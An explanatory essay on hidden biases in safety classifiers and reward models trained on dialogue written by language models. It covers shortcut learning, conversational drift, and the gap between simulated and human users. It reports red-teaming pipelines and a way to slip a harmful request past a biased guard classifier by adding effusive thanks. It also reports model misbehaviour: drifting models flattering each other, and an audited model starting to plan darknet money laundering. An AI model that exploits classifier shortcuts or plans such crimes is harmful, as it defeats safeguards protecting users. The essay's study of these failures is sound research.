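# Hidden biases in safety training data generated by conversations between language models

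## How conversations between models become safety training data

Synthetic dialogue is conversation text written entirely by language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers use it to train safety classifiers, which label prompts or responses as harmful or harmless, and reward models, which score responses so that a chatbot can be trained to give high-scoring ones. In a common arrangement, one model plays a person asking for something, another answers, and a third judges whether the exchange was acceptable. The model that writes the text, called the generator, tends to repeat stock phrases, avoid certain subjects, and favor a particular kind of answer. These tendencies may unintentionally pass into whatever a developer trains on the text, and a developer who tests the new system on more text from the same generator may never notice them.

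A safety classifier, also called a guard model, usually runs separately from the chatbot. In the mental-health chatbot Ash, which *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes, a separate classifier reads users' messages for signs of suicide or self-injury risk. When it confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources, regardless of what the chatbot is writing. Somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as a risk. *Llama Guard* (2023), the paper on Meta's guard model, lists two prerequisites, a taxonomy of risks and guidelines on where to draw the line within each.

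Developers use a reward model earlier, while they are still training the chatbot. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, and training shifts the chatbot toward responses with higher scores. Training therefore builds the reward model's biases into the chatbot's behavior, whereas a classifier's biases cause it to block harmless text and miss harmful text.

### Why developers generate the data

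Both systems need thousands of labeled examples, and harmful ones are scarce because most people never ask a chatbot for anything dangerous. Transcripts of sensitive conversations, such as counseling sessions, are private and expensive to prepare (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*). Hiring people to invent examples also costs money, and it limits how many and how varied the examples are. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) started from this problem in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* and had a model write half a million questions for a chatbot. Only 3.7% drew an offensive reply, but that still produced 18,444 failures, far more than a team would want to write by hand.

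Developers can also regenerate the data quickly. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generate classifier data from a written policy, so when a new threat appears they can edit the policy and run the generator again. The practice has grown, and the pipeline behind the guard model in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) draws on 74 open-source language models.

The main methods for generating this data date from 2022. In February, Perez and colleagues used one model to "red-team" another by searching for inputs that made it misbehave, while a classifier labeled the replies. They did this to test a chatbot, but developers still use the same division of labor to build training sets. In December, *Self-Instruct* (2022) introduced a way for a language model to write its own training tasks. The process starts from 175 human-written instructions, according to *Principle-Driven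 Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). The model adds new ones, a filter removes those that are poor or repetitive, and the developer trains on the rest.

In *Constitutional AI*, published the same month, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used a model for the labeling as well. Their feedback model read two responses to a provocative prompt and chose the less harmful one, guided by one of 16 written principles. It made 182,831 choices, and a model had also written about three quarters of the prompts. The team combined these choices with 135,296 human-labeled comparisons of helpfulness and trained a reward model on both.

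### One dialogue through the pipeline

Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, describe each stage of a recent pipeline. It starts with a written policy on computer crime, which blocks requests that seek to harm systems or people and allows education, defense and authorized work. A model used the policy to write 10 one-sentence personas and 200 scenarios, half violating the policy and half complying with it. For each combination of persona and scenario, it wrote 15 short dialogues, each with one request and one response. The model was "helpful-only", meaning that its developer had trained it to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, graded the resulting 53,333 dialogues, and this filter removed about one in eight, leaving 46,623.

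In an invented example of such a pipeline, the persona is a retired schoolteacher who looks after the family's computers. The scenario, from the permitted half, is a forgotten password on her own home router. The simulated user, a model instructed to play the human, writes, "Hello! I seem to have forgotten my router password. Could you please help me get back in?" The answering model replies, "Of course! Hold the reset button for ten seconds, then use the password printed on the label." A labeling model compares the exchange with the policy and labels it "harmless". The filter keeps the dialogue because the label matches the half the scenario came from.

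In the forbidden half, the same schoolteacher wants to get into her neighbor's router, and the answering model also complies. Martin and Roger want it to comply so that the classifier can learn what both the request and the response look like in an unsafe exchange.

Training a reward model also requires a second answer for comparison. Suppose the generator produces another reply that declines to discuss passwords at all. A judge, which is a language model prompted to score or compare responses, picks the reset instructions, and the pair enters the training set as one preferred and one rejected response.

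### Scripts, conversations and debates

Martin and Roger's generator wrote both the request and the response. Many longer dialogues are made the same way. For *MHDash* (2026), a platform for testing mental-health assistants, GPT-4o wrote both sides of ten-round dialogues between a person seeking support and a person giving it. Dialogues scripted by one model are coherent, and Gong and colleagues note that the makers of one counseling dataset chose them over conversations between two models because human raters found them more natural. But the model that writes the question also knows the answer, so the user may seem to respond to the counselor only because the same model wrote both.

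The alternative is to give two models separate prompts and let them talk. When both are instances of the same model, this is called self-play. Gong and colleagues told their simulated patient to be reluctant, doubtful of advice and a little disorganized, and their counselor to be brief and to validate feelings. At every turn, each side received the conversation so far. The conversations often continued until they reached a turn limit, and after several turns the patient sometimes began to counsel, though the prompts had asked for neither. Safety researchers also use this arrangement. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) paired a patient simulator with GPT-5-chat and Qwen3.5-27B to produce 800 transcripts.

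Developers can approximate a live simulated conversation more cheaply. In *TurnWise* (2026), GPT-4.1 writes several user turns independently, and the developers stack them into a conversation. This avoids the expense of a live simulated user and the tendency of long exchanges to drift.

In debate, models argue over a safety question instead of acting out a scene. In *RedDebate* (2025), several models argue in rounds and an evaluator marks each argument safe or unsafe. When two model evaluators were checked against human labels on 315 arguments, they did well enough that the paper suggests using them in place of human annotators, or at least as a first filter. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses debate for safety evaluation.

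The habits that the training data inherits depend on how the conversation is generated. If one model writes both sides as a script, both sides have that model's habits. Two different models each bring their own habits, and their interaction can add behavior that appears in neither prompt.

### The two training objectives

A safety classifier turns a text into a probability *p* that the text is harmful. Write *y* = 1 if the label is "harmful" and *y* = 0 if it is "harmless". The usual training objective is cross-entropy, which for one example is

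loss = −[ *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*) ]

The router dialogue has *y* = 0, so only the term −log(1 − *p*) remains. The loss is about 0.11 if the classifier puts the chance of harm at 0.1, and 2.30 if it puts it at 0.9. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. Martin and Roger use an ordinary language model as the classifier, prompting it to answer 1 or 0 and computing the loss on that token alone. Sharma and colleagues apply cross-entropy at every position in a chatbot's answer, so that their classifier can cut the answer off midway, and add a next-word-prediction term to keep training stable.

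For a reward model there is no correct number to aim at. Nobody can say that the reset instructions deserve 7.4. What the developer has is a preference, and the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons, converts scores into preferences. If *r* is the score, the probability that the preferred response beats the rejected one is σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is

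loss = −log σ( *r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected) )

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2 points, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to both doesn't change it. Labels can also be probabilities. Bai and colleagues used their feedback model's probabilities for the two options as targets and got much better results than with all-or-nothing labels.

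Neither formula accounts for why a text received its label. Using any feature that separates harmful from harmless texts, or preferred from rejected ones, will lower the loss, even if the feature is there only because of who wrote the text.

### Where bias can enter

The prompt that began the schoolteacher's dialogue already narrows the range of cases the classifier is trained on. Martin and Roger told the generator to avoid grey areas when it invented scenarios, which makes for clean labels. But according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open guard model, the hardest cases in real use are close to the policy line, where legitimate and harmful requests share a vocabulary. A generator that follows Martin and Roger's instruction won't write an ambiguous scenario in which the schoolteacher tries to get into the router of a sister who is in hospital.

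The simulated user also adds a manner of speaking, which here includes a greeting, a "please" and no typing errors. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, generated prompts tend to be clean in wording and uniform in style, which makes classifiers look more accurate than they will be on real traffic. In an extreme case, Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for provoking offensive replies, and 78% of its questions in one setting contained the word "invisible". Most were variations on what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Reinforcement learning caused this repetition, and a generator working from a plain prompt is more varied. Still, a classifier trained on the repetitive questions could have learned to treat the word "invisible" as a sign of a harmful prompt.

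The answering model adds its own habits to the data, some as obvious as saying "Of course!" and others less visible. Gong and colleagues compared scripts by GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that the choice of generator affected how the patient's emotions changed over the conversation, while specifying a topic or length made little difference. GPT-4o's patients started out less distressed, and their distress fell about twice as far. This is good evidence that the generator affects the dialogue, but nobody in that comparison trained a classifier, so whether one would pick up these differences remains untested there.

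A model then labels the conversations. Careful people disagree about some of these labels, but the model will tend to settle such cases the same way each time. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, when more than one annotator judged a conversation unsafe, they chose the same turn as the onset of risk in 61% of cases and turns more than one apart in 25%. A labeling model may also favor its own writing, which is called self-preference. Filtering can bias the data as much as labeling can. *PsychēChat* (2026) kept a counseling dialogue only if the simulated client ended it free of negative emotion. It used the remaining 1,003 dialogues to build training data for several models, including one that analyzes safety risk, so the source material for that model included no conversation that ended badly.

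Finally, the base model, which is the existing model that the developer trains further, already has associations of its own, and these affect which patterns it picks up most easily. For one experiment, Martin and Roger needed general instruction data, and the set they chose came with answers by various GPT models. They replaced these with new answers from the base model they were training, Qwen3, because they expected the originals to also teach it a new speaking style, though they did not measure this effect.

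### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it in the world. Suppose the generator writes "please" in most harmless requests and leaves it out of most harmful ones, because curtness is its idea of how bad people talk. Suppose also that real people say "please" about 30% of the time, whatever they are after. The counts are invented:

| | With "please" | Without "please" |
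|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, harmful | 20 | 480 |
| Synthetic data, harmless | 450 | 50 |
| Real messages, harmful | 30 | 70 |
| Real messages, harmless | 2,970 | 6,930 |

A classifier that only checks for the word "please" and flags every request without it is right on 930 of the 1,000 synthetic examples. On real messages, it flags 70% of the harmful ones and 70% of the harmless ones, so it can't distinguish between them. Researchers often summarize such performance as AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one, with 0.5 as chance. Here, AUROC falls from 0.93 on the synthetic data to 0.5 on real messages. Testing on held-out synthetic data would not have revealed the problem, because the same generator produced those examples and "please" would predict harmlessness there too.

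Real classifiers do learn rules that their developers did not intend. Martin and Roger trained a model to flag computer crime, with a prompt about computer crime only, but it also began to flag chemical harms and misinformation. In its training data, the examples of computer crime were also the only examples of harm, so a rule for flagging either one fit the data. Another model, trained on harmful requests, kept answering "yes" to them even after the question was changed to whether the user was French. Further training on general instructions largely fixed both problems.

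Classifiers that score well on synthetic text vary widely in how well they score on human text. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard both reached an AUROC close to 1.0 on synthetic test dialogues. On a corpus written by people, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, but Llama Guard 3 dropped to 0.695. A detector trained only on synthetic data scored 0.919, so a classifier trained on generated text can still work on human text. We can't tell from these scores which features each system relied on, and a drop may have causes other than a shortcut. The paper does identify length as a possible shortcut in an existing corpus of multi-turn attacks, where the confound was serious enough to rule out using the corpus as a main point of comparison.

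One countermeasure is to write examples in matched pairs. For each harmful subcategory in its policy, the *HaloGuard 1.0* pipeline produces a benign twin with the same topic and similar vocabulary but a different intent. For example, a request about a neighbor's router might be paired with one about the user's own router, so that the word "router" doesn't predict whether a request is harmful. Matching vocabulary does not necessarily equalize tone, however. If the generator still leaves "please" out of the harmful requests, the shortcut in the table remains.

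## What happens when two models talk at length

When two language models talk for dozens of turns, they tend to drift. They agree more, repeat themselves, copy each other's manner, and sometimes swap roles. Where they end up depends partly on which models are talking, so a dataset of long synthetic conversations could contain habits of its generator that barely show in a single reply. Several groups have measured this drift, but none trained a safety classifier on the transcripts, so it is still an inference that the drift would bias a classifier.

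In long conversations, language models can gradually depart from the personality their developer specified, which is usually called persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites early evidence from a 2023 role-playing framework, in which models flipped roles, and a 2024 experiment, in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. It also cites 2026 work that found a direction in models' internal activity along which they move away from their assistant character. This happens especially when the conversation turns reflective or the user is vulnerable, and people who build mental-health datasets simulate vulnerable users on purpose.

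### Twenty-turn debates

Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics, including school uniforms, the death penalty and Pokémon GO. They told both debaters they were in "a vibrant online discussion forum", gave one a reason to support the proposition and the other a reason to oppose it, and let them talk for 20 turns. They ran the debates between two copies of the same model (self-play) and between two different models (mixed play).

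Ko and Geiping compared where the debates ended up by converting each response into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A debate about zoos would naturally be far from one about corporate taxes, so they subtracted the average embedding for each topic. The result should reflect who is talking and how they talk more than the topic. The self-play debates started close together and then spread apart, with each model moving toward its own region. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like basins, after attractors in dynamical systems, which are states that a system approaches from many starting points.

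Their basin separation score measures how distinct the regions are. Take the final responses of model *A*, one per topic, and let μ(*A*) be their average position. The spread *W*(*A*) is the average squared distance from those endpoints to μ(*A*). For another model *B*, let *D*(*A*, *B*) be the average squared distance between an endpoint of *A* and an endpoint of *B*. The score uses whichever other model is nearest:

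*S*(*A*) = min over *B* of *D*(*A*, *B*) / *W*(*A*)

Ko and Geiping interpret a score above 1 as meaning that the nearest other model's endpoints are farther away than the model's own spread. All eight models score above 1, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

But no model could have failed. The average squared distance between two clouds of points always breaks down into three parts:

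*D*(*A*, *B*) = *W*(*A*) + *W*(*B*) + ‖μ(*A*) − μ(*B*)‖²

Dividing by *W*(*A*) always gives a score of at least 1, so a score above 1 is no evidence that two models' endpoints occupy separate regions. Two clouds of endpoints with equal spread that coincide exactly would score 2. Four of the eight models score below 2, which is possible because their own endpoints are widely scattered and those of the nearest other model, Gemini Flash, are tightly clustered. Low scores don't prove that the regions overlap, since clouds in 384 dimensions can be separable even when their centers are close.

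Other measurements in the same paper support a weaker claim, that most of the models moved to a characteristic region without converging on a point. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points are closer to their own group than to any other, was 0.066 when Ko and Geiping grouped the endpoints by model. That score is low, but random relabeling almost never produced one as high. Grouping by topic gave −0.032, but they had already subtracted the topic averages, which left little room for a higher score. The word "attractor" also fits some models better than others. Between the first turn and the last, the spread across topics shrank for Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 and grew for the other five.

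Ko and Geiping ran two checks on whether the debate format produced the pattern. When they replaced the supporter and opposer with two neutral "discussants", the models still separated. When they repeated selected debates with three random seeds, the runs returned to comparable regions. They present both results as plots without a separation statistic, so the checks rule out an obvious artifact but don't measure how stable the regions are. They also ran Claude Opus 4.5 for only 10 turns, for budget reasons.

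### How partners pull on each other

In mixed play, most models ended somewhere between their own self-play endpoint and their partner's. Ko and Geiping measure how far each model moved as a fraction of the distance between the two, where 0 means no movement toward the partner and 1 means reaching the partner's endpoint. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average of the seven models in mixed play, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, at 0.67. However, GPT-4.1 nano's ranking as the most malleable model is based on a single pairing, with the closely related GPT-4o mini. Haiku pulled four of its five partners more than they pulled it. With the fifth, Qwen 3.5, the difference was too small to tell which model pulled more.

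Over 17 pairings, the two models' endpoints were on average 24% closer together than in self-play. Some of the apparent movement toward the partner is probably noise. If a model's self-play debate happened to end far from its average, its next debate would probably end nearer to that average, and the formula would tend to count part of that change as movement toward the partner.

The behavioral measurements are easier to interpret. Another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored each turn for traits such as agreement and flattery. Claude Haiku's most distinctive habit was commenting on the conversation itself. These comments made up about 7% of its argumentative content in the first turns and 48% in the last, and its partners adopted the habit. In a debate about phones in schools, Haiku kept asking whether the two models had really tested their consensus, until Gemini Flash Lite praised its "critical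 metacognitive insight" and began to do the same. Flattery also spread, most strongly from Gemini Flash Lite, Qwen 3.5 and GPT-4o mini. In one debate on school uniforms, Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini ended by thanking each other for being inspiring.

Agreement also generally rose over the conversations, from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the closing ones on a scale from −1 to 1. Hedging fell by about three quarters, rebuttals became rarer and vocabulary narrowed. If a classifier were trained on late turns, its training data would contain very little disagreement or doubt, even though the developer had assigned the two speakers opposite sides.

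### The "spiritual bliss" conversations

The best-known case of drift comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. The model's 2025 system card, a document on its behavior and safety testing, describes connecting two instances with open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the instances soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then moved on to profuse gratitude and poetry, and by turn 30 most conversations were about cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, emoji or silence in the form of empty messages. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

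Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had not trained for this behavior. Later accounts often inflate its frequency. A forum post, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, puts it at about 100% of open-ended conversations, and Ko and Geiping put it at more than 90%. Anthropic gave a figure of 90–100% for the early talk about consciousness, and said only that "most" conversations reached the spiritual ending.

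Two less famous numbers from the same tests are more relevant to training data. When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before anything spiritual happened. In automated safety tests, where Claude had a specific task or role, it still reached the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one of these, an auditor was trying to provoke dangerous behavior, and Claude began by planning a darknet network with cryptocurrency laundering but ended in the bliss state, writing "The gateless gate stands open."

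Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that conversations between two instances of Claude drift because a small bias accumulates. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, open-minded and curious, which gave it a slight hippie bias, too weak to notice in an answer about flatworm genetics. When two instances talk, each builds on the other's replies, and the bias grows. If each turn strengthened it by 10%, an invented figure, it would roughly double after seven turns and be about 17 times as strong after 30. A human partner would normally interrupt this by changing the subject.

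This account is consistent with the short conversations ending before the bliss stage, but nobody has tested it directly, for instance by varying the size of the initial bias and checking whether the ending changes. Some of Ko and Geiping's results are also hard to reconcile with it. Claude Haiku became less flattering as its debates went on, and models without an assigned side did not simply grow more extreme in their initial opinions. So for at least some traits, amplification can't be the full explanation.

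A more mundane explanation is that the conversations had nothing left to cover. If they would naturally finish at turn seven, a 30-turn experiment forces 23 more turns. Anthropic's later tests are consistent with this. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports results from 200 open-ended self-play conversations for each of several Claude models. The bliss ending appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. Newer models got stuck in other ways. Claude Opus 4.6 ended up exchanging single emoji in 57% of its conversations, and 55% of Mythos Preview's ended in a circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't end.

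The particular ending therefore depends on the model version and can disappear with the next release, but the tendency to end up somewhere odd has persisted. In these tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 also made the conversation itself its main topic in half of its open-ended conversations. This supports Ko and Geiping's finding of the same habit in debates, where they used a different prompt and a different measure.

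### Models that lose their roles

Generated training dialogues usually have assigned roles, unlike Anthropic's open-ended conversations. Roles help, but models don't reliably keep them. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had customer agents negotiate with seller agents over hotel rooms, cars and supplies. They looked for "echoing", in which an agent abandons its role and talks like its partner. In their hotel example, the customer starts proposing packages as if it worked for the hotel. Echoing occurred in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting, and began around turn 7.6 on average. Customers echoed more than sellers, which suggests that simulated users may be prone to it too. Doctor and patient agents echoed less, in at most 30% of conversations.

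Telling agents explicitly to represent only their own side reduced echoing in some models but did not eliminate it. Requiring each reply to begin with a statement of the agent's role worked better, reducing the rate to 9% in the GPT and Claude Sonnet models that Shekkizhar and colleagues tested. Checking that the task was finished would not have caught the problem, because the team counted echoing only in conversations that ended in a completed deal.

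In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) found a simpler fix while generating dialogues as data. They paired a simulated client with an advising model and capped each conversation at 20 messages. When the models received an ordinary transcript as their history, human annotators found role-mirroring in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair. Luo and Laban then stored the dialogue with neutral speaker names and relabeled it before each turn, so that each model saw its own lines labeled "self" and the other's "partner". Mirroring fell to zero in all nine pairings, though the client's answers about its own worries and emotions still drifted.

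Confusing transcripts may therefore cause some of the behavior that looks like a deep tendency of models. Formatting probably doesn't explain all of it, since Shekkizhar and colleagues still saw echoing when they gave each agent its own version of the history. But a developer who finds simulated patients giving advice, as Gong and colleagues did, should check the transcript format before attributing the behavior to the model.

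### Whether the drift reaches a classifier

These effects have little chance to occur in many safety datasets. Martin and Roger's dialogues end after a single exchange. A single model scripted the longer dialogues in *MHDash*, so no second model could make it drift. Live simulations, such as Gong and colleagues' counseling conversations, are more susceptible.

Drift would matter only if the conversations were live and fairly long. Seven or eight turns is a reasonable rough threshold, based on when echoing tends to begin and when Claude Opus 4 ended its conversations. Shorter conversations aren't necessarily safe, because GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 rarely echoed but did so around turn three or four. A developer can also let conversations end naturally, as in Luo and Laban's pipeline, where a separate model detects thanks and goodbyes and stops the dialogue there.

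The drift would also have to be related to the label. In the schoolteacher example, the answering model might instead refuse to help with the neighbor's router. That conversation would stop after two turns, while the one about her own router would run to a 20-turn limit and end in repeated mutual thanks. A classifier trained on both could learn that effusive thanks mean "harmless", or that long conversations do. An attacker could then get a harmful request past it by adding effusive thanks. If both conversations drifted in the same way, the thanks would not help predict the label, and the main harm would be wasted text.

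Drift could also make labels inaccurate. The darknet conversation is harmful at the start and reads like a meditation at the end. If a developer labels the whole transcript "harmful" and trains on excerpts, some of the excerpts labeled harmful will be harmless Buddhist verse. Filtering each excerpt separately would probably remove these. It would be less likely to catch a simulated patient who has started to sound like a counselor, because each sentence would be plausible if a counselor had said it.

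Reward models are partly protected because their loss depends only on the difference between two scores. If both candidate replies follow the same drifted conversation, whatever they share cancels out. The reward model learns the bias only if the judge consistently prefers the reply that goes along with the drift more, such as the warmer of two thank-you messages.

A developer could test the effect of drift directly and fairly simply by generating one set of long conversations, training one classifier on the opening turns and another on an equal amount of text from the later turns, and comparing them on conversations with real people. If the classifier trained on later turns did worse on the same kinds of harm, and improved once the developer fixed the transcript format and let conversations end naturally, drift would be the likely cause.

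## How simulated users differ from human users

Drift takes several turns to develop, but a simulated user can differ from a person from the first message. When researchers gave models and people the same kinds of task, the models were usually more polite, wrote more and revealed more information at once. The gap varies with the model and the task, and some recent simulators argue with the assistant more than people do. The researchers were testing assistants and evaluation methods, so applying these results to safety classifiers is an inference.

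### People and models as customers

Several comparisons use τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests. Normally a language model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave the role to people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 participants in most groups. Each person did four of 18 retail tasks, such as exchanging a keyboard, with an agent built on GPT-4o.

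Simulated customers used politeness markers such as "please" or "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions in 18.8%, compared with 9.8%. Politeness varied much less among the human groups, from 18.7% of turns for Nigerians to 21.4% for Kenyans, though Nigerians asked questions in only 4.3% of turns.

The agent's success in serving people varied more. It completed 50.6% of tasks for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the AAVE group had only 22 people. The two dialect groups were about equally polite and wrote turns of similar length, so neither explains the gap. With AAVE speakers, the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details. Differences between countries were not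 statistically significant.

Seshadri and colleagues also measured how well simulated customers predicted the agent's success with real ones. They sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs, then averaged the gap between its success rates with simulated and real customers across the levels. The average gap was 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers.

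The method produces part of this gap. Tasks at the hardest level had failed in all five simulated runs, so people could only do as well or better. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of those tasks were probably easier than the simulated runs suggested. This affects both dialect groups, so the difference between them is more informative than either group's result alone.

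### Style, information, clarification and reaction to failure

In a larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people in the United States on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. They divided the differences into four dimensions.

Simulated users differ from people in communication style. People wrote turns of three words or fewer 29.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of turns, compared with 15.3% for people. Comparing average turn length can miss such differences, because a simulator can match people's average and still almost never answer with just "yes". In Seshadri and colleagues' study, simulated turns averaged 13.4 words, which was within the range of the human groups.

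The second difference is that simulated users tend to give more information at once. In one example, a customer was returning an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. The person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. On a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two turns, compared with 32% for people.

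Clarification covers users' questions and their expressions of doubt. As a simulated user, GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of turns, twice the human rate, even when its instructions were unambiguous. For example, when instructed to exchange a luggage set, it wrote a message questioning whether it was cursed with bad luck.

The last dimension is reaction to failure. GPT-4o switched to another approach in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people, and people used more accusatory language. This is the weakest of the four findings because Zhou and colleagues searched all turns for keywords without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. The finding also doesn't hold for every model. In the 50-task sample, GPT-5-mini switched approach less often than people did, and GPT-5-mini and people each used emotional language in 1.3% of turns.

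To combine such measurements, Zhou and colleagues scored each one by how close the simulator's value *M* was to the human value *H*:

score = 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For GPT-4o's politeness, this gives 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. Averaging the scores within each dimension shows where GPT-4o is least like people:

| Dimension | GPT-4o compared with people | Groups of people compared with each other |
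|---|---|---|
| Style | 31.5 | 87.4 |
| Information | 84.4 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.6 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to failure | 72.4 | 93.5 |

Simulated users differ from human users most in style, by far. Even so, simulated customers made the agent's job easier overall. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

### Conversations without a fixed script

Customers in τ-bench follow detailed instructions, which limits how much they can vary. The differences can be larger when users have more freedom. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) had 146 people and a set of simulated users plan trips, recipes, gifts and courses of study with an assistant. Simulated users were polite in 99.84% of conversations, compared with 4.71% for people. They also gave positive feedback in nearly every conversation, while people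 did so in a quarter, and they promised to follow the assistant's advice in 96%, compared with 14% for people. Simulated users' turns averaged 178 tokens (words or pieces of words), and people's averaged 37. The two groups had different sets of tasks and partly different assistants, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) built a framework for multi-turn simulation that starts from about 1,000 real conversations between people and chatbots. A model summarizes what each person was trying to do, and a simulated user then pursues the same goal with a new assistant. The framework compares the two sets of conversations on eight dimensions: intent, feedback, emotion, personal details, knowledge, length, language and errors. It compares whole distributions because a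 dialogue can look realistic on its own even when the collection contains far too many like it.

People wrote about 150 words per conversation. Models prompted to act as users wrote between 309 and 2,102 words, and they generally praised the assistant more and disclosed more about themselves. Giving them a persona suited to the task made the disclosure less realistic for all three models. For a question about diabetes, the persona might be a newly diagnosed adult. A simulator with that persona tends to mention the diagnosis, whereas a person might just ask what to eat.

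These results suggest that simulated users are too agreeable, but some newer models push back more often than people do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had just challenged or endorsed a position the user held, and had models write the user's next message. Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna pushed back 27.1% of the time after both challenges and endorsements, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back after half of all challenges.

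Luna responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. When challenged, it pushed back 21.1% of the time if another model judged the assistant correct and 48.8% if that model judged the assistant wrong. For people, the figures were 19.3% and 23.8%. In one conversation, the assistant agreed with a user's mistaken claim about black holes. The real user kept defending the claim, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong. Huang had not planned this part of the analysis in advance, and language models supplied all the labels.

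### What makes simulated users more realistic

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Seshadri and colleagues told their simulator to use politeness markers at most once or twice per conversation. Its predictions of the agent's success improved by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers, 6.2 for Indian participants and 4.2 for Kenyans, but worsened by 2.4 points for Standard American English speakers and 1.0 for Nigerians. The new prompt also moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level, so some of these changes may be noise.

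More ambitious prompts have had mixed results too. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. The share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share containing a dash rose from 59% to 73%, against 1.7% for people, and the simulator's overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that simulated search users wrote 37.5 words per message, against 12.8 for real ones, and that a classifier could still tell the two apart after every prompt change, with an AUROC of at least 0.85. Only changing the model's weights closed the gap. Huang found that showing Luna real replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to the human rate but didn't make it more sensitive to being challenged.

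Simulated users substitute for people better when they are given detailed profiles, at least for evaluating assistants. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people got help with math or writing a document, then rated the assistant. Simulated users repeated the tasks, and a model rated those conversations. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings by rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the assistants in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Adding profiles of each person's knowledge, preferences and writing habits raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for math and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

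This is good evidence that simulated users can stand in for people for ranking assistants, and they cost $0.09 per math conversation instead of $5.33. However, Dou and colleagues extracted the profiles from the human conversations they were trying to reproduce, which a developer without such conversations can't do. Even with the profiles, simulated math students wrote 23.5 words per message, down from 89.5 but above the 15.5 that humans wrote, and simulators often failed to reproduce grammar mistakes and sentence fragments.

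Some simulators can pass for human in a blind test. In *PersonaForge* (2026), judges rated 72% of simulated sessions as human, compared with 75% of real ones. The test used only 16 transcripts of each kind, and the researchers had matched the number of turns and standardized the formatting to remove surface cues. Those controls make sense for judging realism, but a classifier trained on the raw text could still use the cues they removed.

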